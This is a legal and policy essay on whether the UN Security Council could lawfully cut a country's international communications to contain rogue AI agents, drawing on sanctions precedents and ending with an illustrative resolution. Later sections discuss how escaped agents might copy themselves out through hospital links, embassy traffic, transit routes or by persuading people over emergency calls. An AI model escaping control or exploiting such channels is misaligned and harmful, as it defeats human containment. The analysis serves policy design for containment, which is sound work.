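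The United States had jamming equipment, but in a memorandum of 5 May 1994, Frank Wisner, a senior Pentagon official, advised the White House against using it. He concluded that jamming would be ineffective and expensive. The only suitable platform was Commando Solo, a modified aircraft that cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and needed a fairly secure area to operate in. Mountains would weaken the signal, and international legal conventions complicated the plan.

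An hourly cost of $8,500 was tiny beside what was at stake, and critics have quoted the figure against the Clinton administration ever since. The legal difficulty was real but could have been overcome. On 17 May, twelve days after the memorandum, the Council found that the situation in Rwanda threatened peace in the region. It could then have authorised jamming, which would have resolved most of the doubts about one state interfering with another's broadcasts, but it did not. Rwanda held a non-permanent seat on the Council that year, and the government whose allies were carrying out the killings kept its representative there. Rwanda had no veto, however, so its presence does not explain the Council's inaction.

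The case of RTLM shows that even a limited measure can be hard to agree on. The station was identifiable, its broadcasts were public, and silencing it would have done ordinary Rwandans very little harm. Governments still delayed over the price, technical doubts and legal concerns while the killing went on. A proposal to isolate a country because of rogue agents would involve a less certain threat and far more harm to the population.

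The case is only a limited precedent for cutting internet links to contain software. Jamming targets what a broadcaster tells people and leaves every other channel open. Cutting links would stop a great deal of speech, but not because of its content. Jamming also actively interferes with a transmission, whereas carriers could cut internet links by withholding service.

### The proposal to cut off North Korea's internet

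Brockman-Hawe made an early legal argument for internet sanctions in *Using Internet “Borders” to Coerce or Punish*, a 2007 student note in a Boston University law journal. He defined them as the removal of internet access from computers within a specific geographic area. He said that governments were increasingly filtering content at their borders, and that the same techniques might let other states enforce international decisions.

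He chose North Korea as his example because of its history of brinkmanship and its comparatively few telecommunications links, which make a cut easier to carry out. He also argued that, in some cases, internet sanctions could share the advantages of "smart" sanctions, which try to target those responsible for a policy and spare everyone else. He left telephone, fax and post out of his proposal, partly because he thought cutting them would probably cause more humanitarian harm in North Korea than cutting the internet.

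Brockman-Hawe presented the note as the start of a discussion and did not claim to have settled the legal questions. He raised general concerns that internet sanctions could conflict with human rights, harm a regime's opponents, and make it harder for the UN and aid organisations to work inside the country. He weighed the drawbacks and benefits in legal and political terms but did not estimate them in money or lives.

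North Korea suits his argument unusually well. Most of its people have no access to the global internet, so a cut would fall mainly on officials, the armed forces and a small elite. A country that hosts rogue agents would probably lack most of the features that made internet sanctions look "smart" in North Korea. The agents need large amounts of computing power, and the places that have it tend to be well connected, with hospitals, banks and millions of households on the same networks.

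It is also unclear how much precedent Brockman-Hawe had. His introduction refers to an instance in which the Council "required" telecommunications sanctions, but he heads the discussion "Telecommunications Sanctions Already Considered". A measure that members only considered, like the Rhodesian draft, bound no one. Even a binding order about one group's telephones would be weak evidence that the Council may lawfully isolate a whole population, because its effects would be so much smaller.

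The Council did not take up his idea. From 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile programmes, starting with arms and luxury goods and later adding coal, textiles and most refined oil. It never ordered states to disconnect the country from the internet. North Korea's main connections run through China and Russia, so these two permanent members would have had to help carry out such an order as well as agree not to veto it.

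### From whole countries to selected targets

By the time Brockman-Hawe wrote, the Council had changed how it used sanctions. In the 1990s broad embargoes, above all the one on Iraq, caused severe hardship among people who had no say in their government's conduct. In 1997 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for sanctions that were "less blunt and more effective". Governments, UN officials and researchers then met at the Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm conferences to work out how to design them. The usual sanctions became asset freezes and travel bans on named people, and embargoes on particular goods such as weapons or diamonds.

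Brockman-Hawe believed that these sanctions had avoided many of the humanitarian crises of the past and were increasingly reaching their goals. The second claim now looks too generous, since North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006 and five more by 2017 while the sanctions against it kept growing. Still, the humanitarian reason for the change has lasted, and the Council has not imposed a new general trade embargo on an entire country since Haiti in 1994.

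Article 41 still allows "complete" interruption of communications, but this history has changed what members expect in a draft resolution. A proposal to cut off a whole country would look like a return to the embargoes the Council gave up, and members would ask why its sponsors could not name the companies and data centres instead. In case A, they might also ask why the population should suffer when its government is cooperating.

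The usual model of targeted sanctions does not resolve those questions, because it depends on someone changing course to regain a bank account or a visa. Freezing a minister's assets might put pressure on the host in case B, but it would not affect the agents in the meantime. In case A, there may be nobody to pressure.

Arms embargoes are a closer match. The Council still often applies them to a country's entire territory, because the aim is to keep weapons out rather than to punish everyone who lives there. A draft resolution on rogue agents could similarly deny the host state whatever the agents most need, perhaps new AI chips or the highest-capacity data links, while leaving telephone calls and low-speed connections open. This might not contain the agents, since a capable one might manage with very little bandwidth.

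The North Korean sanctions suggest that the move away from broad measures can be reversed. Each resolution added only particular goods, but after eleven years, at the end of 2017, the sanctions covered most of what the country exported and limited much of what it could buy. Measures against a host state could grow in the same way, from a few data centres to all commercial data traffic and then to nearly everything, without the Council ever voting on whether to isolate the country.

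## Whether rogue agents in a country are a threat to the peace

Before the Security Council can order states to isolate a host state, it must make a finding under Article 39 of the Charter. Rogue agents that endanger people or property in other countries could very probably support such a finding, because the Council has already applied the article to dangers as different as terrorism and disease. The Council does not appear to have applied it to AI, and its members would probably argue more about the evidence than about the law.

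### The three findings

Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and then recommends or decides how to respond. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state's use of armed force, so it does not fit agents that no government controls. Breaches of the peace have so far involved fighting, as in the Falklands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990. De Souza Dias argues that the term could also cover other physical harm, so agents that had already wrecked a power grid might qualify. But the sponsors of a resolution would gain little by claiming a breach, because a threat to the peace gives the Council the same powers and is easier to show.

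Under Article 39, the Security Council can find a threat to the peace even if no one has broken the law. It might still find one in a country whose government did everything it could to stop the agents and failed. Whether the host state is legally responsible for the agents is a separate question, which matters more to states that want to act without the Council.

The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes findings of such a threat as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal. The judges in *Tadić* largely agreed but added that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. De Souza Dias reads the Council's practice as requiring some direct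 or indirect danger to peaceful relations between at least two states. Whether a court could enforce these limits is a separate question, but in practice a finding depends on persuading the Council's members.

### The argument for a finding

The case for treating the agents as a threat to the peace can be set out in four steps:

1. The agents are causing serious harm in other countries, or soon will.
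2. The host state cannot or will not stop them.
3. The Council has treated comparable dangers as threats to the peace.
4. The Council may therefore treat these agents as one.

The Council may find that rogue agents in a country are a threat to the peace, but it does not have to. Its earlier findings do not bind it, and it has been inconsistent. It called the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security, but in 2020 it described the far larger COVID-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace and security, a weaker phrase that does not allow it to use its enforcement powers.

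### How much harm, and how soon

According to de Souza Dias, the Council has looked for at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm, even for unusual threats. She is unsure whether damage to data alone would be enough, but she expects the distinction between physical and digital harm to weaken. One of her examples of a possible threat is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, though the Council made no finding about it. NotPetya hit the country's main airport and state banks, and shut down the automatic radiation sensors at Chernobyl, so staff had to take readings by hand.

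By that standard, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, since nobody has reported physical damage. Agents that disabled hospitals or water treatment in several countries would be a much clearer case. Agents that steal money or passwords on a large scale fall between the two, and the Council would have to decide how much economic loss endangers peace.

The Council can find a threat to the peace before the worst harm has happened, because a threat is by definition something that may still get worse. It has done so before. In resolution 1540 of April 2004, it found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened peace, and required every state to adopt laws to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. No terrorist group had obtained a nuclear weapon, but the Council acted early because a law against it would have been of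 little use once one had.

Resolution 1540 is a limited precedent for cutting off a country because of rogue agents. When the Council adopted it, governments knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and investigators had just exposed a Pakistani scientist's network that sold nuclear technology. The claim that agents will soon cause a disaster might rest on a laboratory test or a forecast that other experts reject. The resolution also required states to pass laws, which is a much milder measure than cutting off a country's communications. The Council can lawfully act on a prediction in either case, but its members would reasonably want better evidence before isolating millions of people.

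### A host that will not act, and one that cannot

Resolution 1267 of October 1999 is the best precedent for a host that refuses to act. The Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. In December 1998 the Council had demanded that the Taliban stop giving sanctuary and training to terrorists. Ten months later it found that their failure to respond was itself a threat to international peace and security. It demanded that they hand over bin Laden, and ordered a flight ban and an asset freeze to start in a month unless they complied.

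The Council relied on the Taliban's refusal to address a danger on territory they controlled, and did not have to show that they had planned the bombings. In a similar resolution on rogue agents, the Council could rely on the host state's refusal to shut down named data centres.

Resolution 1267 also helps to answer a host state that blames someone else for the danger. Bin Laden was born in Saudi Arabia and had moved to Afghanistan from Sudan, but in 1999 the Council directed its measures at those sheltering him. Article 39 concerns the present danger, wherever it began. If an American company built the agents and they copied themselves abroad, the host could still fairly ask why it should lose its communications for a mistake made in California. That complaint is a good reason for the Council to make demands of the developer's government too. The Council could require that government to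 have the company hand over technical records and help shut the agents down.

A host that wants to stop rogue agents but cannot would be in a similar position to Somalia. In 2008 the Council noted that the Somali government lacked the capacity to stop pirates, found that piracy was aggravating a situation that already threatened peace, and authorised foreign navies to enter Somali waters with the government's consent. A host might also be unaware of the agents. Security Council Report says that weak oversight and outdated systems can let others launch cyber operations from a country without its authorities' knowledge.

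The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a host state. In resolution 1373, adopted just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it treated any act of international terrorism as such a threat and required every state to cut off terrorists' money and deny them safe haven. Like resolution 1540, resolution 1373 named no country as the source of the danger. The Council could make the same kind of general finding about AI systems that escape human control, and require all states to watch for them in their data centres. But before isolating one country, Council members would expect to hear why that country in particular must be cut off, and the obvious reason is that the host cannot or will not act.

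### A danger with no human behind it

*Aware but Unwired*, a paper on the Security Council and AI from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. Terrorists and weapons smugglers fit this description, but rogue agents may not be acting on behalf of any person or government.

In resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Security Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no aims and cannot negotiate, but it copies itself and crosses borders, and the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could not contain it alone. The finding is therefore the closest precedent for rogue agents in case A, where the host state asks for help. The Council also linked the disease to possible unrest in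 countries recovering from civil war, so the finding did not rest on illness alone. Sponsors of a resolution on rogue agents would have a stronger case if they made a similar link, for example by showing that hospitals and food supplies were failing or that neighbouring governments were blaming each other for the attacks.

Resolution 2177 supports finding a threat to the peace, but it also makes isolation harder to justify. The Council ordered no enforcement measures and called on states to lift the general travel and border restrictions they had imposed on the countries affected by Ebola, because isolation was hampering those countries' response. The host in case A could face a similar problem if its engineers needed foreign colleagues or software to regain control of the data centres. However, a channel open to foreign engineers might also be open to the agents, whereas doctors could enter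 West Africa while health workers screened people leaving it. The Council could reasonably choose isolation for agents after opposing it for Ebola, though it would have to explain the difference.

### Proving where the agents are

The RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents suggests that much would depend on proof of who was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the culprit was a rogue agent that had spread as widely as the scenario described.

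The participants all represented one government, but some Security Council members might themselves be suspects. A member that believed China was responsible would be unlikely to vote to isolate a third country because of rogue agents, and China might see the proposal as a disguised accusation.

The Council may not need to know who is responsible for an act to find that it threatens the peace. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council adopted resolution 1530, which blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The attackers were Islamist extremists. The mistake embarrassed the Council, but the bombings were a threat to the peace regardless of who carried them out.

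To isolate the agents, the Council would also have to identify correctly where they are running. If it cut off the wrong country, it would harm that country's people and leave the agents connected. Finding the machines may be easier than finding whoever gave the orders, but it is not simple. Attackers can route their traffic through hijacked computers in other countries, and Security Council Report notes that the evidence is often spread across several jurisdictions. If agents had copies in ten countries, they might also appear to come mainly from whichever country their victims examined first.

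The Charter sets no standard of proof for finding a threat to the peace. Much of the evidence would come from AI companies and intelligence agencies, which other governments may not trust. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out to be wrong, and a government accused of hosting rogue agents would surely cite that case.

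Under Article 34 the Council can investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. It could send engineers to examine the suspected data centres if the host state let them in. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, so it would have to assemble a team during the emergency. A standing list of experts whom several rival governments had already accepted would save time, and might make their conclusions harder to dismiss.

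### What the Council has said about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's invitation. According to a machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called malfunctioning AI systems a "huge area of concern". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that people did not understand these systems, and compared building them to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss the subject yet.

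Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a second formal meeting on AI, convened by the United States in December 2024, and informal ones in December 2023 and April 2025. In October 2024, all fifteen Council members agreed to a presidential statement supporting more systematic attention to scientific developments insofar as they affect international peace and security. The statement gives some support to the view that AI can fall within the Council's mandate. However, at another AI meeting in September 2025, Russia still questioned how AI as a general theme related to that mandate.

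Council members have found it difficult to agree on anything more specific. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI that recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes that the statement took no direct position on how to govern AI. Only four of the Council's fifteen members signed it, so it was not an act of the Council.

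The Security Council's most direct discussion of losing control of AI came on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke, so members heard from both sides of the July break-in. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone.

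Bengio's words come close to the language of Article 39, but he spoke as a guest without a vote. A government could later use them to explain why loss of control belongs before the Council, though they do not show that any member accepted his description.

The governments' positions mostly concerned regulation. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted countries to build their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. These positions don't establish how either government would vote in an emergency. A government can reject permanent international rules for AI companies and still support a finding that agents shutting down its hospitals threaten the peace, and one that wants strong rules might protect an ally from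 isolation.

On 24 November 2026 the Council held an open debate on technological change and conflict resolution. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that Guterres named three main risks: military uses of AI, disinformation, and an uncontrolled race to develop the technology. He did not include agents escaping control among them. Latvia, which held the presidency that month, had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to set up a global framework for regulating AI. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* adds that Latvia and Greece had created an informal expert group on emerging threats, due to first meet in November. The group might eventually give members some of the technical advice they lack.

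As of the beginning of December 2026, the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution devoted to AI or found AI to be a threat to the peace. *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. The paper is mainly about AI in armed conflict and disinformation, and the implications are probably even less developed for agents that nobody controls.

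Before an emergency, the Council could state that the loss of control over an AI system can amount to a threat to the peace, and describe the kinds of harm and evidence it would look for. This would spare members an argument about the Council's mandate while the agents were spreading, without committing anyone to isolating a country. The permanent members may not agree even to that. The same paper argues that they lack the consensus needed to create a new AI body or agenda item.

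### The four cases

In case A, the Council could follow the Ebola resolution and describe the agents' spread as the threat, without criticising the host. The host's request for help would also settle much of the argument about proof, since its government would be confirming that the agents were there. It should therefore be relatively easy for the Council to find a threat to the peace, though members would still have to decide whether isolation was the right response.

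Case B is closer to the Taliban's refusal to give up bin Laden. The Council could demand that the host shut down the data centres and, if it refused, find that the refusal was a threat to the peace. But few people doubted in 1999 that bin Laden was in Afghanistan, and this host might deny that the agents existed. If it also refused to admit inspectors, its denial would be less convincing, though not proven false.

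The legal argument is no weaker in case C, where a permanent member protects the host, but that member can veto both the finding and the measures that would follow. It probably would not claim that rogue agents can never threaten peace, because it might one day want the Council to act against another country's agents. It could more easily say that the evidence was poor or that the host needed more time. Good evidence would make these excuses harder to defend but could not prevent the veto.

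Article 39 does not exempt permanent members, so the agents in case D could be as much a threat to the peace as those in a small country. If the company that built them was also based there, the host could not complain that the danger had begun abroad. The host could still veto any finding about itself. A general finding that named no country, like the one in resolution 1373, would be more likely to pass, because the host might accept new duties to secure its data centres. But such a resolution would not require anyone to cut off the host's communications.

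## The legal limits on isolating a whole population

The Security Council could probably lawfully order a host state's isolation, provided it allowed for medical care and aid and did not intend to harm the population. Lawyers disagree about what else the law requires. Some say the Council must respect the Charter and perhaps a few rules that no state may set aside, and that everything else is a policy choice. Others say it must also respect human rights, which would make a total communications cutoff with no end date hard to defend. No court has a general power to annul a Council resolution, but some courts can annul the laws that carry it out.

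### The Charter's purposes and peremptory norms

Article 24(2) of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, which Articles 1 and 2 set out. The first purpose, taking effective collective measures against threats to the peace, supports isolation, while the purpose of promoting respect for human rights weighs against it. Article 1 also mentions justice and international law, but only in relation to the peaceful settlement of disputes. Lawyers who favour broad discretion for the Council can therefore argue that the drafters did not apply those standards to enforcement.

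Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures. A host state therefore cannot use it to object that its data centres are its own affair. The principle of good faith in Article 2(2) is more useful to the host. The Council's members would be abusing their power if they knew that the agents had gone and kept the country cut off to ruin its economy.

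But these provisions are very general. In *Judicial Review of Security Council Decisions*, a report for an association of international lawyers, Wolfrum (2017) accepts that Article 24(2) legally restricts the Council, but records the objection that the UN's purposes and principles are too vague to restrain it much.

Peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, are rules from which no state may depart, even by treaty. Many lawyers think a Security Council decision that broke one would be void. Isolating a population would not normally break any of them, but it would if the Council used isolation to destroy an ethnic group by cutting off its food and medicine.

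Wolfrum points out that nobody has produced a complete list of these norms. Some scholars would include almost every civil and political right, but others reply that states may suspend several of those rights in an emergency, which is when the Council uses its enforcement powers. Governments may never suspend the right to life, so the host's best argument would concern people who died because hospitals lost their connections. But that right protects people against arbitrary killing, and a cut that made serious provision for hospitals would be hard to describe as arbitrary killing.

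### Whether human rights bind the Council

In *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, Wood and Sthoeger read the Council's powers broadly. They hold that it may choose any measure short of force that stays within the Charter and, on what they call a widely held view, within peremptory norms. The Council has often promised to limit the harm its sanctions do to ordinary people. Wood and Sthoeger consider these promises matters of policy, and think a state cannot refuse to carry out a binding measure because the Council has not kept them. They also see the move away from broad embargoes in the 1990s as a policy choice that the law did not require.

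Wood and Sthoeger consider the Council's dependence on states to carry out its decisions the most important restraint. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would immediately stop observing the sanctions on Libya for religious duties, humanitarian emergencies and the organisation's own business. It threatened to stop complying altogether unless Britain and the United States let a court in a third country try the Lockerbie suspects. The two governments eventually agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. This restraint would be even stronger against an order to isolate a population, because a single neighbour that thought the order cruel could defeat it with one fibre line.

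The Rwanda tribunal gave the broad view some support in the case of Joseph Kanyabashi, a former mayor accused of genocide. Morris (1998), in *Prosecutor v. Kanyabashi, Decision on Jurisdiction*, quotes its ruling that the Council has "a wide margin of discretion" in deciding when and where a threat to the peace exists. But the judges were discussing whether a threat existed and whether the Council was right to act, and they accepted that the Charter's enforcement provisions bind the Council. The ruling is therefore weaker support for the claim that the Council may do whatever it likes to a population once it has found a threat.

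Lawyers who think human rights bind the Council give several reasons, which Wolfrum sets out. Some find the duty in the Charter's own articles on human rights. Others rely on good faith, arguing that the UN cannot promote human rights treaties and then disregard them. Others argue that the main rights have become customary law, which binds international organisations as well as states. Wolfrum considers it safe to say that the Council must observe human rights, but he declines to choose between these foundations.

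The UN committee that monitors economic and social rights took a similar position on sanctions in 1997. It said that people do not forfeit their basic rights because their leaders have endangered peace, and that those who impose sanctions should take these rights into account when designing them, monitor the effects and respond to disproportionate suffering. The committee's opinion is not binding, but it concerns harm done from outside a country, so it is more relevant to isolation than most of what UN bodies have written about the internet.

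Human rights law allows governments to restrict most rights if the restriction has a legal basis, is necessary for a legitimate aim and does no more harm than that aim justifies. The two views could therefore lead to the same resolution. They differ most clearly over whether doubts that isolation would work matter legally. Under the reasoning in *Tadić*, such doubts do not make an order unlawful. On the human rights view, a measure that cannot contain the agents cannot be necessary, so Vermeer's doubts about cutting every link would become a legal argument against the order.

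The broad view fits the Council's record better, since states kept treating the embargo on Iraq as binding through years of severe hardship. The human rights view has a firmer basis in the Charter's text than its critics sometimes admit, because Article 24(2) refers the Council to a list of purposes that includes human rights. A government drafting an isolation order would be wise to satisfy both views, since it needs the cooperation of states on both sides.

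### What UN bodies say about internet shutdowns

In 2012 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states separate from the Security Council, declared that people have the same rights online as offline. In 2016 it condemned deliberate disruption of access to information online where this violates human rights law. In a 2022 report, the UN human rights office said that governments should never impose blanket shutdowns. It said that narrower ones need a clear and public legal basis, a legitimate aim, the least possible reach and duration, advance approval from a court or similar body, notice to the public and a way for people to seek redress.

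These texts are not binding, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information, binds the states that have joined it. Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the committee monitoring the Covenant has expressed concern about shutdowns with a vague or unstated legal basis.

The Security Council has paid much less attention to the subject. *Wavering Resolutions* (El Kadouri, 2024), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, examined 340 Council resolutions from 2001 onwards and found the Council lagging behind other UN bodies. In resolution 2720 of December 2023, for example, the Council recognised that civilians in Gaza needed telecommunications, but it neither expressly demanded that anyone restore them nor set a timetable for doing so.

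The rules on shutdowns mostly concern governments that cut off their own people, often during protests or elections. They apply most directly in Case A, where the host asks for isolation and so helps cut off its own population. In Case B the cut comes from abroad, and the Covenant obliges a state to protect people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. A family in the host state is outside France, and a French carrier's refusal to pass on its messages probably does not bring the family under French jurisdiction. But the Covenant protects information "regardless of frontiers", so a student in Paris who could no longer reach that family would have a more plausible claim against France.

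Isolation also differs from a typical shutdown because it cuts only the links abroad. A government that switches off mobile data may stop people from finding an ambulance across town, but under isolation local calls should still go through. Patient records, payment systems and ordinary business software might still become unavailable, because many countries keep them on foreign servers.

Some of the procedural safeguards are hard to apply to an emergency order. No court approves Security Council resolutions in advance, and public notice would give the agents time to copy themselves elsewhere. The requirement that a cut be as narrow and short as possible is much easier to apply. Rodenhäuser's questions about wartime disruptions are a useful guide, even though the law of war applies only in armed conflict. He asks how long the disruption lasts, which services it affects, how large an area it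 covers and what it does to civilian life. He also says that neither human rights law nor the law of war forbids such disruptions in all circumstances, so the human rights office's position on blanket shutdowns is not settled law.

### Which courts could review the order

In *Tadić*, the Yugoslav tribunal's (ICTY) *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* held that the Charter does not treat the Security Council as "unbound by law". The judges could review the Council's decision to create the tribunal because they needed to know whether it was lawful before they could try anyone. They added that the scope for review narrows as the Council's discretion widens, but does not disappear, particularly where a decision manifestly contradicts the Charter's purposes and principles. One of the five judges, Li Haopei, objected that the tribunal had no power to conduct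 this review.

The International Court of Justice took a similar course in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. It said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs, but then considered the objections to their decisions because it had to do so to answer the question before it. A host state might therefore get its arguments heard by suing a country that cut its links, if some treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The General Assembly could also ask for an advisory opinion. In a dissent in the Lockerbie cases, which Wolfrum quotes, Judge Stephen Schwebel argued against going further, because a court able to overrule the Security Council would take away the Council's primary responsibility for peace.

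European courts offer a more practical route, because they can review the measures that carry out a resolution without ruling on the resolution itself. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his assets. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the freeze as it applied to him. According to the court's press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges reviewed only the EU regulation, and annulling it did not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. EU members could thus have remained bound by the resolution even though the regulation implementing it was void. The court kept the freeze in force for up to three months while EU governments corrected its faults, because Kadi might otherwise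 have moved his money beyond the reach of a new freeze.

Kadi won mainly because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. But parts of the European Court of Justice's September 2008 decision in *Kadi* would help a government defending isolation. The judges accepted that authorities need not warn people before freezing their assets, because a warning would defeat the purpose. They also held that an important enough aim can justify serious harm to people who bear no responsibility for the problem, which would describe nearly everyone in an isolated country. However, the judges noted that national authorities could release frozen money for rent and medical costs, and a court would probably look for similar exemptions in an isolation order.

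The European Court of Human Rights' June 2016 decision in *Al-Dulimi* shows how a resolution's wording can affect judicial review. After the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior members of his government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Switzerland moved to confiscate assets belonging to Khalaf Al-Dulimi and a company he ran. The Council had listed him as a former finance chief of the Iraqi intelligence services. The Swiss courts said they could not examine whether he belonged on the list. The European court found that this violated his right to a fair hearing. It held that national courts must at least be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary, unless a resolution clearly excludes judicial review.

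Both cases concerned named people with assets in Europe, whereas a person in an isolated country might struggle to send a claim to a European court. A company in Germany that had lost its customers in that country would find it easier to sue. The larger problem is that rulings can take years. Kadi waited almost seven years for his judgment, and the ruling in *Al-Dulimi* came almost a decade after Switzerland ordered the confiscation. Judges can sometimes suspend a measure while a case continues, but they might hesitate to reconnect dangerous agents after only a preliminary hearing. The resolution itself would therefore have to provide most of the population's protection.

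### An illustrative resolution for Case B

The following text illustrates how the Council could meet these objections in Case B, where the host refuses to act and no permanent member protects it. No state has proposed this text, and its time limits are only examples. It assumes that the Council has already demanded that the host shut down three named data centres and ordered states to block traffic to and from them, and that both steps have failed.

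1. The Council finds that the AI agents running in the named data centres, together with the host's refusal to shut them down, are a threat to international peace and security. It acts under Article 41.
2. All states shall, within six hours, interrupt electronic communications between the host and their territory, including by satellite. This does not cover communications inside the host, or traffic that only passes through it and that carriers can keep separate.
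3. States shall continue to permit calls to and from emergency services, medical communications by listed hospitals, communications that aid organisations need for their work, and official communications by embassies and the UN.
4. A committee of Council members, advised by engineers and public health experts, shall report each week on the agents and on the effects of the cut. It shall decide requests for further exemptions within 24 hours.
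5. States shall reconnect the host one network at a time, once inspectors confirm that the named data centres are off and that the network is free of the agents.
6. Courts may examine whether a state has applied the exemptions arbitrarily.
7. These measures end after 14 days unless the Council renews them.

The finding in clause 1 ties the measure to a specific danger in specific buildings, which helps rebut a charge that the Council is using the agents as a pretext. It does not prove that the agents are there, so the sponsors would still need evidence that other governments could examine.

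The scope of clause 2 is already limited, which answers the objection that the Council should have tried something narrower. The clause leaves local networks running so that people can still reach ambulances and schools, but this also lets the agents communicate freely inside the host. It exempts transit traffic to protect other countries, but agents that broke into the host's transit equipment could hide messages in traffic passing between its neighbours. Carriers would need to route that traffic around the host or use fibres that do not connect to its networks.

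The **emergency calls** in clause 3 matter mostly in border areas and on ships and aircraft, because local calls stay inside the country. Permitting them helps protect the right to life, but it also leaves a narrow channel for data. An old dial-up modem could receive about 56 kilobits a second over a telephone line. At that speed, copying one terabyte, a plausible size for a large AI model, would take about four and a half years. But sending a short instruction to a copy abroad would take seconds, and an agent with a synthetic voice could try to persuade whoever answered to help it. Carriers could reduce the risk by connecting these calls only to staffed emergency centres.

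Hospitals are the most dangerous exemption. An agent could transfer a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second in less than a day, and a carrier could not easily distinguish its encrypted traffic from a scan sent to a specialist. It would be safer to give each hospital a new satellite terminal and a clean computer that nobody connects to the hospital's network. Doctors could use this equipment to consult colleagues abroad, but it could not restore every automated system that relies on foreign servers, so some patients would still suffer. Rodenhäuser recommends satellite links as a backup for medical services and aid organisations during wartime disruptions.

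Resolution 2664 of December 2022 is the best model for protecting aid. It created an exemption across the Council's asset freezes for money, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs. UN bodies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, and charities taking part in UN aid plans are among those who may use it without a committee's permission for each payment. The Council asked them to make reasonable efforts to limit any benefit to people under sanctions. The resolution covers only asset freezes, so the Council would have to write a similar exemption for a cut in communications.

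Resolution 2664 allows aid to continue even if a little of the money reaches a warlord, and the freeze on the rest of his money still largely works. A similar exception for communications might be intolerable, because isolation may have failed completely if even one agent gets out through an aid agency's laptop. A general permission would still be useful, since agencies could not wait for approval of every message, but it should cover separate equipment rather than their existing office networks. Mobile cash payments to families would be harder to protect because they run over the same phone networks as everything else. Paper messages through the Red Cross could preserve some contact between relatives without giving the agents an electronic channel.

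Embassies and the UN need to communicate so that the host can negotiate and inspectors can do their work. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects official messages, including coded ones. A Security Council order could override that protection, but doing so would needlessly antagonize every government with an embassy there. Foreign carriers cannot inspect coded messages, so an agent inside an embassy's computers would be very hard to detect. Embassies could use isolated terminals, or send couriers across the border if they suspected a break-in.

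All four exemptions involve the same trade-off. Broad exemptions make the order easier to defend as proportionate, but if they let the agents out, the population suffers for nothing and the cut is hard to justify as necessary. Separate equipment with a few known users is the best compromise, although installing it would take longer than a six-hour deadline allows. Unless states stock the terminals in advance, the first days of isolation would be much harder on hospitals than the text suggests.

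The monitoring in clause 4 responds to the 1997 committee's demand that those who impose sanctions monitor their effects. It depends on the exempt channels working, because a country without communications has difficulty reporting patient deaths. The 24-hour limit also makes the process much faster than the UN's existing one for people listed over links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Wolfrum reports that the independent official who reviews their requests for removal normally has four months just to gather information, which is longer than a dialysis clinic could wait.

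Clause 5 makes reconnection depend on inspection because agents could stop sending messages and wait, so silence is weak evidence. In Case B, however, the host may refuse to admit inspectors. The resolution could let outside engineers examine remote evidence instead, but they would be less certain, and the Council would have to decide how long people should remain cut off because their government refused inspection.

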